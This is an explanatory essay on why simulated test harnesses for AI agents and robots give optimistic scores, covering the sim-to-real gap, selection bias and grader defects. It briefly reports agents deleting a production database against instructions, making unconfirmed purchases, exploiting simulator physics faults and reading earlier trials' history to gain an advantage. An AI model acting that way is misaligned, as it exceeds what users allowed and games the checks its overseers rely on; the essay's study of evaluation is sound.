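# Why simulated test environments for AI agents tend to err toward optimism

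## What a simulated test contains and what its score claims

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. Most current agents run on a language model, which reads a request, calls software tools (to look up an order, send an email or move a robot arm), reads the results and picks the next step. Before a company puts an agent to work on real customers, money or machinery, it usually tests the agent in a simulated environment that stands in for the real one. The simulation may be a copied database with imitation tools, a second language model that plays the customer, a recording of last year's share prices, or a physics engine. People use the test score to predict how well the agent will do in deployment, when it works on real tasks. These predictions tend to be too optimistic, in large part because the designers left things out of the simulation.

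### A refund agent under test

Take an online shop that wants an agent to handle refunds. A developer writes a test harness, the code that sets up each task, runs the agent, supplies the world's responses and scores the result. Stripped down, it is a loop:

```
for task in tasks:
    db = fresh_copy(shop_records)
    run(agent, tools(db), simulated_customer(task))
    passed = (db == task.expected_records)
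```

Suppose the task concerns a cracked kettle that cost $40. The harness loads a clean copy of the shop's records, with the order marked as delivered and the complaint as open. It gives the agent the shop's refund rules and a few tools. A language model plays the customer from a short script. The agent asks for the order number and calls its tools, and each call immediately changes the copied records. When the conversation ends, the grader (the part of the harness that decides whether the agent succeeded) compares the records with the ones the task's author wrote in advance: one refund of $40, complaint closed, everything else unchanged. The agent passes if the two match. The harness then discards the copy and starts the next task. The score is the share of tasks the agent passes.

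Real harnesses look much like this. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and wrote every tool as a short function with a fully predictable effect. They kept the records and rules as simple as they could, partly because simple rules make the right answer easy to write down. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a refund test and explains that a grader should check the records because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

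The loop is four lines long and makes at least seven assumptions about the shop. Its second line gives every run a private copy of the records, so although a harness may run hundreds of tasks in parallel, no two agents touch the same order, and no human clerk edits it halfway through. In the third line, nothing happens unless the agent or the customer does something, so the agent can take ten seconds or ten minutes over a step and find the shop unchanged. The tools answer every call. The customer wants the refund and gives the order number when asked. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found such simulated customers more cooperative than real people. Nobody competes with the agent for the last replacement kettle in stock, and nobody tries to trick it into refunding an order that never existed. When the loop returns to its second line,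 the next run gets a fresh copy of the records, without any mistakes the agent made in the last one.

Resetting the test environment after a mistake removes the lasting consequences the mistake could have in real use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes two agents that had looked capable in their makers' internal assessments. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In a harness like the one above, either event would count as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted date.

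### The gap, and four places where it arises

Robotics researchers have long had a name for the difference between performance in a simulator and performance outside it: the sim-to-real gap. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write it as a subtraction, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry the formula over to agents built on large general-purpose models:

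$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose its actions, and ψ is a measure of success. If the refund agent passes 90% of its simulated tasks and gets 70% of real requests right, G is 20 percentage points. A positive gap means the test was optimistic, and a negative gap means it was too harsh.

Da and colleagues require both terms to use the same measure, applied in the same way. This is hard because the harness has the correct records in a file, but nobody in the shop has written down the correct outcome of every complaint. The company uses reopened tickets or customer ratings instead, and ends up subtracting one kind of quantity from another.

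Often there is no real-world score to compare with the simulated one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which looks at code-writing agents for the physical world, finds that most results come from simulation with no paired real trials. Where real trials exist, they are few. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) puts the usual number at 20 to 30 in robot manipulation. With 25 trials and a true success rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so a 10-point gap between the simulated and real scores would be too small to distinguish from chance.

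Liu and colleagues classify the causes of the gap between simulation and reality using the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The two can differ in what the agent observes, what it can do, how the world responds, and what earns a reward.

What an agent observes in a test can differ from what it observes in real use, as when the test customers all write in English but a real one writes in Chinese. Liu and colleagues cite measurements in which switching from English to Chinese raised the error rate of tool calls from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5, and from 5.5% to 46.5% for the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in a field in Chinese where the software accepted only English.

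A harness offers a handful of tools with distinct names, while a live system may offer dozens, some near duplicates. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report in which OpenAI's toolkit for building agents froze after two servers registered tools under the same name.

The simulation also determines how the world responds to the agent's actions. A simulated refund goes through at once, but a real payment service sometimes times out, and the agent then has to work out whether the customer already has the money before it tries again.

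Reward is the least visible of the four. Suppose the shop has two tools for checking a customer's identity, and one of them charges a fee and takes a minute. The agent gets the same score with either tool because the final records are the same, though the shop's owner would care which one it used. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes this kind of grading as a single yes-or-no check on the end state that overlooks efficiency and interaction quality. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can also pass their grader after processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules.

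Zhou, Yuan and colleagues disturbed 199 short tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each linked to a documented bug or a published study. Across 21 models, typos and rephrasings lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Failed tool calls lowered it by roughly 30%, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed lowered it by roughly 40%.

The harness made the first tool call fail in every failure test, so the 30% is the loss when a fault occurs. The loss in ordinary use depends on how often faults occur. The 40% counts as a "reward" effect only on a generous reading, because the agent receives the misleading information as text, which could equally be classed as observation. Nearly all the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and today's leading models may well cope better. The loss also varies within a category. A typo and a switch to Chinese both change what the agent observes, but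 the switch to Chinese caused a far larger loss.

The scheme has no separate place for rivals, colleagues or attackers. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows where they fit mathematically. In a single-agent environment, the next state of the world depends on the current state and that agent's action; with several agents, it also depends on the others' actions. To the refund agent, an order that somebody else has just cancelled looks like the world responding differently. Most of what the loop omits about other actors therefore falls under "how the world responds", which makes that category very large.

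### Three uses of one score

Suppose the refund agent scores 92%. The shop's owner may want to know how many real requests it will get right, which is a question about level. Someone choosing between suppliers wants to know which agent is better, a question of ranking. The developer who changed the agent's instructions last night wants to know whether the change broke anything; engineers call this a regression test. One harness can serve all three people, and serve them unequally well. Some invented scores show how:

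| Agent | Score in simulation | Score in deployment | Gap G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
| B | 85% | 66% | 19 points |
| C | 71% | 48% | 23 points |

The test ranks the three agents correctly but overstates how well each one performs. A buyer can use it to choose A, but an owner who plans for 80 mishandled requests per thousand will get 260.

A little algebra explains why ranking is the easier job. Write *s* for the simulated score and *r* for the real one, so that *s* = *r* + *G*. Then for any two agents

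$$s_A - s_B = (r_A - r_B) + (G_A - G_B)$$

Any error the two agents share cancels out when their scores are compared. The ranking is wrong only if the worse agent's gap exceeds the better agent's by more than the true difference between them, which for A and B is 8 points. If B depended heavily on tools that answer instantly, its gap might be 30 points instead of 19. It would then score 96%, and the shop would buy the wrong agent.

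The same cancellation helps the developer comparing two versions of one agent, but only for faults the harness can produce. If the simulated tools never fail, the developer can't tell from the score that a change ruined the agent's handling of timeouts. A high score on a regression test is also a poor forecast. Such a test consists of tasks the agent already handles, so Anthropic advises that its pass rate should be close to 100%.

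Even an accurate success rate is an average, which can hide how inconsistent an agent is on repeated attempts at the same task. In Yao and colleagues' simulated shop, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of getting the same task right eight times in a row was only about 25%. The second number matters to a shop that receives the same kind of complaint every day.

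There is decent evidence that test scores are more reliable for ranking systems than for predicting their absolute performance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a score supports a conclusion only with added assumptions, and that claims about absolute performance need stronger assumptions than claims about rank. Its main case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When researchers built a new test set by the original method, image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on it but kept their order. Classifiers take no actions, so this evidence applies to agents only by analogy.

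Robotics allows a more direct comparison between simulated and real results. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared eight policies on real hardware and in a simulator that used a video model to generate what a robot's cameras would show as it moved. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were consistently too low, a negative gap. Some designers now claim only that their simulators rank policies correctly. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) measures how often simulated and real trials agree on which of two robot policies is better, and does not claim to predict absolute success rates.

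Rankings can also fail. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five robot policies in three simulators and on a real arm. The simulators' average rank correlations with the real results were 0.70, 0.58 and 0.40, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. One simulator reproduced the real order perfectly when the experimenters reworded the instructions, but its correlation was exactly 0 when they changed lighting and image quality. In that test, it ranked the best policy on the real arm fourth and the worst second. The study ran only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and disturbance, so part of the disagreement may be chance. A simulator that ranks one set of policies well under some conditions will not necessarily do so for other policies or conditions. Picking the top scorer from a long list adds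 a separate error.

### Why developers simulate anyway

Testing in the real world is slow and expensive, and people sometimes get hurt. The comparison of three simulators involved 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones, each of which needed a physical robot and a scene set up for it. A software team can run automated tests on thousands of tasks after every code change without affecting customers. Anthropic lists these advantages, but also lists a drawback: such tests create false confidence when they do not match real usage.

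Repeatability is an equally important reason to simulate. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times while checking them, and no real customer would repeat the same complaint that often. Li and colleagues also cite privacy, since a realistic test on live data would expose real people's records.

Simulation may be the only decent way to test for dangerous behaviour. In one of DeepMind's generated scenes, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper on the way. The team could then repeat the scene with props.

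But these advantages come from the same design choices as the loop's assumptions. The refund test is repeatable because nobody else edits the records, and it is safe because the harness discards every mistake. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for each trial with good reason, since in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier trials. A harness in which several agents and a human clerk worked on one shared set of records would be closer to the shop, but its author would find it much harder to specify in advance what the final records should be.

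## Why the errors lean toward high scores

Every simulator has errors, and the ones that make the test too easy often outweigh the ones that make it too hard. There are two separate reasons for this. First, developers usually test several agents and keep the one with the highest score, and high scores are partly luck. A short proof shows that this selection inflates scores. Second, designers leave things out of the simulation, and they may leave out more obstacles than aids. This second reason is supported by arguments, and the evidence for them is patchy.

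### The best of ten equal agents

Suppose the shop tests ten refund agents, each on its own random set of 100 tasks, and all ten would get exactly 60% of such tasks right in the long run. Their scores will still differ, because some agents draw easier tasks than others. The standard deviation of a score, meaning the typical size of its random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

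or 4.9 points. Most of the agents will score between 55% and 65%, and the shop will buy the one at the top of the list. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked out how far the best of several equal options overshoots its true value. Their table, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives an average of 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. So the expected best score among the ten agents is 60 + 1.54 × 4.9, or about 67.5%. The shop plans for 67.5% and gets 60%.

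The ten tests were unbiased, but the shop introduced an error when it used their scores to choose. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that picking the option that looks best is reasonable, but its estimated value will be too high.

### The proof

In robotics, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, study the same effect under the name simulation optimisation bias. Their simulator has adjustable settings, such as mass, friction and time delay, whose true values nobody knows exactly. Write ξ for one random draw of the settings and *J*(π, ξ) for the score of policy π under that draw. A developer makes *n* draws and averages the results:

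$$\hat J_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \xi_i), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_n(\pi)\big] = J(\pi)$$

Here *J*(π) is the policy's average score over everything the simulator can produce. The second equation means that the estimate for any one policy is right on average.

Now the developer keeps the policy with the highest estimate. Take any single policy π. The highest estimate on the list is at least as high as π's own, because π is on the list:

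$$\max_{\pi'} \hat J_n(\pi') \ge \hat J_n(\pi)$$

Averaging both sides over all possible draws turns the right-hand side into *J*(π). The result holds for every policy, including the one that is truly best, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] \ge \max_{\pi} J(\pi)$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, because taking the maximum of a list is convex. The left side minus the right side is the simulation optimisation bias. It is zero only if a truly best policy has the highest estimate in every draw. The developer's disappointment is at least as large as this bias, since the policy with the highest estimate may not be the best one.

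The proof does not require the estimates to be independent, and it also holds if ξ is a test task instead of a set of physical constants. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) applies the same inequality to machine-learning models that share one validation set.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who is placed at random on Mars or Venus and must set the spring to fly as low as possible. If the person picks the setting that looks best over 30 random draws, the predicted flight is on average about 0.9 metres lower than even the best possible setting would achieve. The bias shrinks as the number of draws increases.

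### How much luck is in a top score

Ten identical agents, each with its own tasks, come close to the worst case for overshoot. If the agents truly differ, the best one is more likely to score highest, so the overshoot is smaller. Smith and Winkler also calculated the overshoot for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. Their original figure was 0.22 standard deviations, but they corrected it to 0.54 after learning of an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler 2007). For three agents with true success rates of about 55%, 60% and 65%, this comes to 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.2 if all three were equal.

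Giving every agent the same tasks also helps, because an easy set then raises all the scores together. Similar agents gain even less from repeated tries. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, recount that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a comparison platform and released the best. They calculate that such a winner should be held to the same margin as the best of 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the variants are. An outsider sees only the winning score and cannot tell how many variants were tested.

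Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly redrew the tasks in 14 public benchmarks and ranked the models again to estimate the overshoot in the top scores. It ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the overshoot was 0.90 points, larger than 7 of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record score in 2025. On a simulated airline help desk with only 50 tasks, it was about 3 points. Halving the overshoot takes roughly four times as many tasks.

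Selection also happens with a single agent, when a developer tries many sets of instructions (prompts) and reports the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven open models on exam questions in mathematics and law. The winning prompts scored 1 to 3 points above the reference value. Part of that difference comes from how the reference is defined, because it is a weighted mix of all the shortlisted prompts and the best prompt may be better than the mix. The winning prompts scored 0.7 to 0.9 points above prompts that the experimenters picked on one half of the questions and scored on the other half, which is a fairer comparison.

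So luck among a handful of finished agents or prompts adds a few points at most, too little to explain a gap of 10 or 20. But an agent that learns inside a simulator in effect compares an enormous number of slightly different policies, and each one is another chance to benefit from an error in the simulator. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports simulations in which the same fitted model was used both to choose a policy and to estimate its value. The estimates were too high for all three kinds of model tried, and extremely so for one, although which kind was worst depended on the set-up.

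### What the proof leaves open

The gap between the simulated and the real score has two parts:

$$\hat J_n(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \big[\hat J_n(\pi) - J(\pi)\big] + \big[J(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of chance in the draw. The proof shows that, for a policy chosen by its score, this effect is zero or positive on average. The second bracket is the difference between the simulator's whole range and the real world. It can be positive or negative, and the proof does not cover it.

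Muratore and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method assumes that the real system lies somewhere within the range of simulated ones, which nobody can guarantee for a physical machine. When one of their real devices showed a larger gap than the other, they attributed it to an effect missing from the simulator, probably wear on a plastic gear. The refund harness has the same weakness. A developer can vary the customer's patience and message length over a million draws and remove nearly all the effect of luck, but if no simulated payment ever times out, the results won't show how the agent handles timeouts.

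Choosing the agent with the highest simulated score can lead to an overestimate of its real performance, even if the simulator's errors average out to zero across all agents. Suppose the simulator's omissions raise some agents' scores and lower others'. The top scorer will tend to be an agent whose score they raised, such as one that depends on instant answers from its tools.

### Why obstacles may go missing more often

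Leaving an obstacle out of a simulated environment raises the agent's score, while leaving out an aid lowers it. If the simulation has no payment timeouts, the refund agent passes tasks that it would sometimes fail in the shop, but if there is no supervisor to consult, it fails tasks that it could have handed over. No theorem shows which kind of omission is more common, so the claim that scores err high depends on how people build harnesses.

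One argument is that failures are harder to simulate than successes. A refund tool that always works is a short function, but one that sometimes times out has to be able to leave a payment half finished, and the grader then has to accept more than one correct ending. Testing also takes longer. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) warn in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that evaluation time grows exponentially with the number of settings a simulator varies, and they suggest starting with a few.

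The work needed to build obstacles is a weak explanation by itself, since helpful features such as a simulated supervisor take work to build too. The explanation is stronger when combined with the fact that designers notice a missing essential aid more readily than a missing obstacle. If the designer forgets the tool that looks up orders, no agent passes and the designer soon finds out why, but if the designer forgets timeouts, the test runs smoothly and nothing reveals the omission.

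Random obstacles also make scores less repeatable. A payment service that fails now and then gives the same agent a different score each day, so a developer who wants to know whether last night's change broke something has good reason to switch the failures off. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to search benchmarks for defects, including resource limits in the environment and graders that cannot cope with random variation. Treating these as defects is sensible in a test of scientific programming, but a real shop's servers sometimes run slowly or run out of memory. The paper also excludes agents whose actions have irreversible effects, such as purchases and emails, so its method does not cover the test environments where a missing consequence matters most.

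Finally, the failures that obstacles cause look like bugs. A log that ends in a timeout may look the same whether the designer put the timeout there or the harness broke. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which describes a 2024 effort to repair a benchmark of coding tasks, gives an example of broken harnesses: unreliable set-ups that made tests fail whatever the agent had done. A developer who removes all such failures will also remove the realistic ones.

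These are arguments about incentives. Testing them directly would require taking a sample of harnesses, listing what each leaves out, and comparing the number of missing obstacles with the number of missing aids. The available evidence consists of separate cases. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues report that simulators often underestimate friction because it is hard to model, so a robot's motor commands may be too weak to get it moving. Friction also helps a gripper hold things, however, so underestimating it can also make a simulated task harder. The overly cooperative simulated customers that Zhou, Sun and colleagues found are another case of a missing obstacle. DeepMind's video-based robot simulator erred in the other direction, with success rates that were consistently too low.

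### Which mistakes get repaired

Repairs made to a harness after its release may bias scores upward. If a grader rejects a correct refund, the agent's developer reads the log, sees that the agent was right and complains. If the grader accepts a wrong refund, the developer sees a pass and moves on to the failures. Over several rounds of repair, wrongful failures should become rarer while wrongful passes remain, so the average score should drift above its true value.

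The history of SWE-bench fits the first half of this argument. Its grader runs a set of software tests on the agent's code. OpenAI's 2024 repair effort identified three problems: tests so specific that they could reject correct solutions, vague task descriptions, and unreliable set-ups. The first and third affect grading, and both lead to wrongful failures. In 2026 OpenAI re-examined the repaired version. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working solutions. An audit limited to such tasks will find few wrongful passes.

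But the same figures imply that at least 16% of all the tasks could still reject correct work after a repair effort aimed at that problem. So although developers notice wrongful failures more readily, they do not reliably fix them, and a benchmark with such tasks can be too harsh.

Auditors who look for wrongful passes find them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a 2026 audit for both wrongful passes and wrongful failures in SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark. The audit found some tests that were too strict and others that checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

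The lists that auditors work from may also affect which defects they find. Tu and colleagues open their paper by criticising benchmarks for penalising valid work, and their first examples illustrate this. In one, the instructions ask for drugs in chemical notation, but the grader searches for the name "Foscarnet". Their list includes a category for incomplete grading, which would cover some wrongful passes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a less familiar defect, in which a tool reports that it has saved a change when nothing has changed, and the grader accepts the report as evidence of success. Three published lists, with 27 categories between them, had no entry for this defect. An alert auditor might still catch it, so the missing entry only suggests that audits overlook it.

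### How small omissions add up

A designer may reasonably judge that each missing obstacle is too rare to matter. Suppose the refund agent scores 90% in a harness that leaves out four hazards: payment timeouts, edits by a clerk, wrong order numbers and replacements that sell out during the conversation. Each would ruin 5% of the tasks that the agent otherwise gets right, independently of the others. The real success rate is then

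$$0.90 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.73$$

The test is 17 points too optimistic, although no single omission accounts for more than 5.

The result depends on the assumptions. If all four hazards hit the same 5% of tasks, the success rate falls only to 85.5%. If the agent recovers half the time, each hazard ruins 2.5% of tasks and the success rate is about 81%. Unless a hazard is always fatal, it must occur in more than 5% of tasks to ruin 5% of them. In tests by Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, a failed first tool call reduced the models' accuracy by roughly 30%, so such a failure would have to occur in about one task in six to ruin 5% of tasks.

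### When the lean should vanish or reverse

Selection bias is zero when a developer tests one agent once, without having tuned it on the harness, and close to zero when one agent is far better than its rivals. In other cases, the developer can avoid the bias by choosing an agent on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Xu and colleagues randomly split each of their 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. The model that led on one half scored an average of 2.38 points lower on the other half, and the lower score is free of this bias. The overshoot on a half-sized benchmark is about 1.4 times that on the full one. Fresh tasks from the same harness remove only the error due to luck, though, because they share the harness's omissions.

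A simulation that leaves out help available in real use can give too low a score. Suppose the agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 73% once the four hazards are present can pass any case it cannot solve to a colleague, who solves half of them. The shop then resolves about 87% of requests. If customers whose requests still fail can try again the next day, and half of those attempts succeed, the figure rises to about 93%, above the simulation's 90%.

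## Robots that exploit errors in simulated physics

Robotics has the longest record of comparing simulated with real results. That record began in 1991, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned a Paris conference in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Brooks argued that real sensors return fuzzy or wrong readings and that real motion is hard to model.

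Four years later, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They measured the motors and sensors of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, built a simulator from the measurements, and used it to evolve controllers that avoided obstacles or drove towards a lamp. They ran the simulator with no noise, with the noise measured on the real robot, and with double that noise. Simulated behaviour matched real behaviour best with the measured noise, but the researchers judged the match by eye and acknowledged that the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than most robots. Roboticists still often call the sim-to-real gap the "reality gap".

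### How a learning algorithm uses a physics error

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train robots in simulation. A program tries actions, scores the results, and makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score doesn't reflect whether a success came from sound physics or from a fault in the simulator. If driving into a wall brings the simulated robot closer to its goal, training will reinforce driving into walls.

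Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that trained agents exploited an error in the physics of Habitat, a simulator of building interiors used for a navigation contest that year. When a simulated robot hit an obstacle, it slid along the surface, whereas a real robot's bumper stops it on contact. Many video games let characters slide this way because it makes them easier to steer. The agents used the sliding to take shortcuts. The scoring gave them a further advantage because it measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even where that line ran through a wall.

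To measure the effect, the team scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room in 3D and loaded the copy into Habitat. They ran nine navigation agents, all trained in simulation, over the same routes in the real room and the simulated one. Each agent made three attempts at each of five routes, under three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. An agent succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of its goal. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

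The team summarised the results in a sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. If agent *i* scores *s<sub>i</sub>* in simulation and *r<sub>i</sub>* in reality, and bars mark averages over the agents, then

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

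Under the contest's settings, the SRCC for success was 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success in the real room varied widely. A second measure, which also gives credit for short paths, had an SRCC of 0.603. The team then tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of motor noise, and chose no sliding and no noise because that combination had the highest SRCC. The SRCC rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path measure. When agents were ranked by the path measure, the simulation had put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order under the contest's settings, and it put 5 in the wrong order under the new ones.

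The improved figures are probably a little too favorable, because the team chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents and the same room it reported on. Averaging the paper's results for each agent gives a score on the path measure of 0.67 in the contest's version of the simulated room and 0.57 in the real one, so the test was 10 points too optimistic. With sliding off, the simulated average was 0.52, which is 5 points too low.

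The three agents trained with sliding enabled dropped the most, from 0.77 in the contest's simulator to 0.61 in reality. The other six fell from 0.63 to 0.55. The larger drop is consistent with the three having learned to depend on the fault, but they also trained without motor noise, which may explain some of the difference.

### Training on many simulators

Domain randomisation is meant to protect against simulator errors that nobody has noticed and so nobody can switch off. At the start of each training run, the program draws new values for properties such as mass, friction, time delay or lighting. A policy that works only at one exact friction value then scores badly on most runs, so training moves away from it. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues trace the idea to Jakobi, who argued in 1997 that a controller that is reliable under enough noise will transfer to a real robot however inaccurate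 the simulation is. That claim is too strong if every variant shares the same fault, such as Habitat's sliding.

A developer also has to decide how many variants are enough. Muratore and colleagues, whose proof of the simulation optimisation bias appeared in the previous section, built an algorithm called SPOTA to decide this. It first trains a candidate policy on a set of random simulators. Then it makes several copies of the candidate and trains each one further on a fresh set, which produces reference policies. Finally it runs the candidate and each reference on the simulators where that reference trained, and averages the difference in score:

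$$\hat G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \xi_i) - J(\pi_{\text{cand}}, \xi_i)\big]$$

A large difference suggests that the candidate has overfitted, meaning it has learned the quirks of its own set of simulators. SPOTA computes a cautious upper limit for the difference and stops when that limit falls below the developer's chosen threshold. Otherwise it starts again with more simulators. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it repeats the whole training for every reference policy.

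The team tested the resulting policies on two machines without further training. The ball-balancer tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the plate's centre, and the cart-pole moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 40 attempts on the ball-balancer and 10 on the cart-pole. Policies trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in all but two ball-balancer trials and in every cart-pole trial. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the ball-balancer's true friction differed from the single value used in training.

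Policies trained on randomised simulators mostly worked on both machines, including those from EPOpt, a randomisation method that lacks SPOTA's stopping rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence for randomisation, but it provides little evidence about whether the stopping rule helps.

### Simulated and real scores for robot arms

Much recent work concerns general manipulation policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) made a simulated copy of a cheap hobbyist arm and its surroundings. Hickok ran four such policies on the same 45 table layouts in simulation and on the physical arm, along with an agent in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol plans the work and one of the four policies does the grasping. None of the five had trained on real data from that set-up.

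| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |
| Average | 56% | 35% | 21 points |

The simulator ranked all five policies in the correct order, with a Pearson correlation of 0.90, but overestimated how well each one performed. In 67 cases, a policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the same layout in reality, or the reverse. The simulated attempt succeeded in 57 of those cases. One cause was that the real plastic bin weighed far less than the simulated one, so the arm kept knocking it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones.

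Simulated and real scores can have a correlation of 0.90 and still differ by 21 points, because adding 20 points to every simulated score, or halving them all, leaves the correlation unchanged. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, the simulator picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by 31 points on average. These errors matter most for safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tests whether robot arms finish a task without knocking things over. Its simulated and real rates of safe success had a correlation of 0.88, and the simulator ranked three policies correctly in all four settings, but it could not predict how often the unsafe behaviour would occur.

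Most published correlations between simulated and real results are high. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials, though a follow-up on cluttered scenes, *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), found 0.79. For soft objects such as stuffed toys, the lowest value in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) was 0.897. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites 0.989 across eight policies for RoboWorld, a simulator that generates video.

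These figures need some discounting. They usually come from the people who built the simulator, who chose the tasks and tested only a handful of policies. SIMPLER, an influential simulator, was one of the three in the comparison described earlier. Its makers had reported strong correlation, but Hickok points out that it agreed only weakly with the real ranking there. The coefficient also depends on which policies are included. One very bad policy and one very good one are almost enough to produce a high value. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* warns that the value is unstable among policies of similar real ability.

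Many studies therefore add a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, this takes the largest difference in real score between each policy and any other that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, then averages those differences over all the policies. The measure rises more when the simulator swaps a good policy with a bad one than when it swaps two nearly equal ones. Hickok's result was zero, the best possible, but with only five policies the 95% confidence interval reached 0.169, so the data are compatible with real mis-rankings of 17 points.

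### Simulations that score too low

Some simulators make robots look worse than they are. *GSWorld* (2025), which builds photorealistic copies of real scenes, compared two policies on four tasks, and all eight simulated success rates were below the real ones. One policy averaged 41% in simulation and 50% in reality, and the other averaged 43.5% and 55%. In *X2Real* (2026), a single policy completed one task in 80% of simulated attempts and 100% of real ones. It also moved its gripper differently in simulation than in reality. The policy did badly on three precision tasks in simulation, and including them lowered the correlation across tasks from 0.96 to 0.74.

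The direction of the gap may depend on where the policy was trained. Both of these studies used policies trained on real robot data, so the simulated images and contacts were unfamiliar to them. Hickok's policies had learned the tasks from simulated demonstrations, so the real table was unfamiliar. If so, much of the optimism in robotics comes from training and testing agents in the same simulated environment, not from simulated physics being especially easy.

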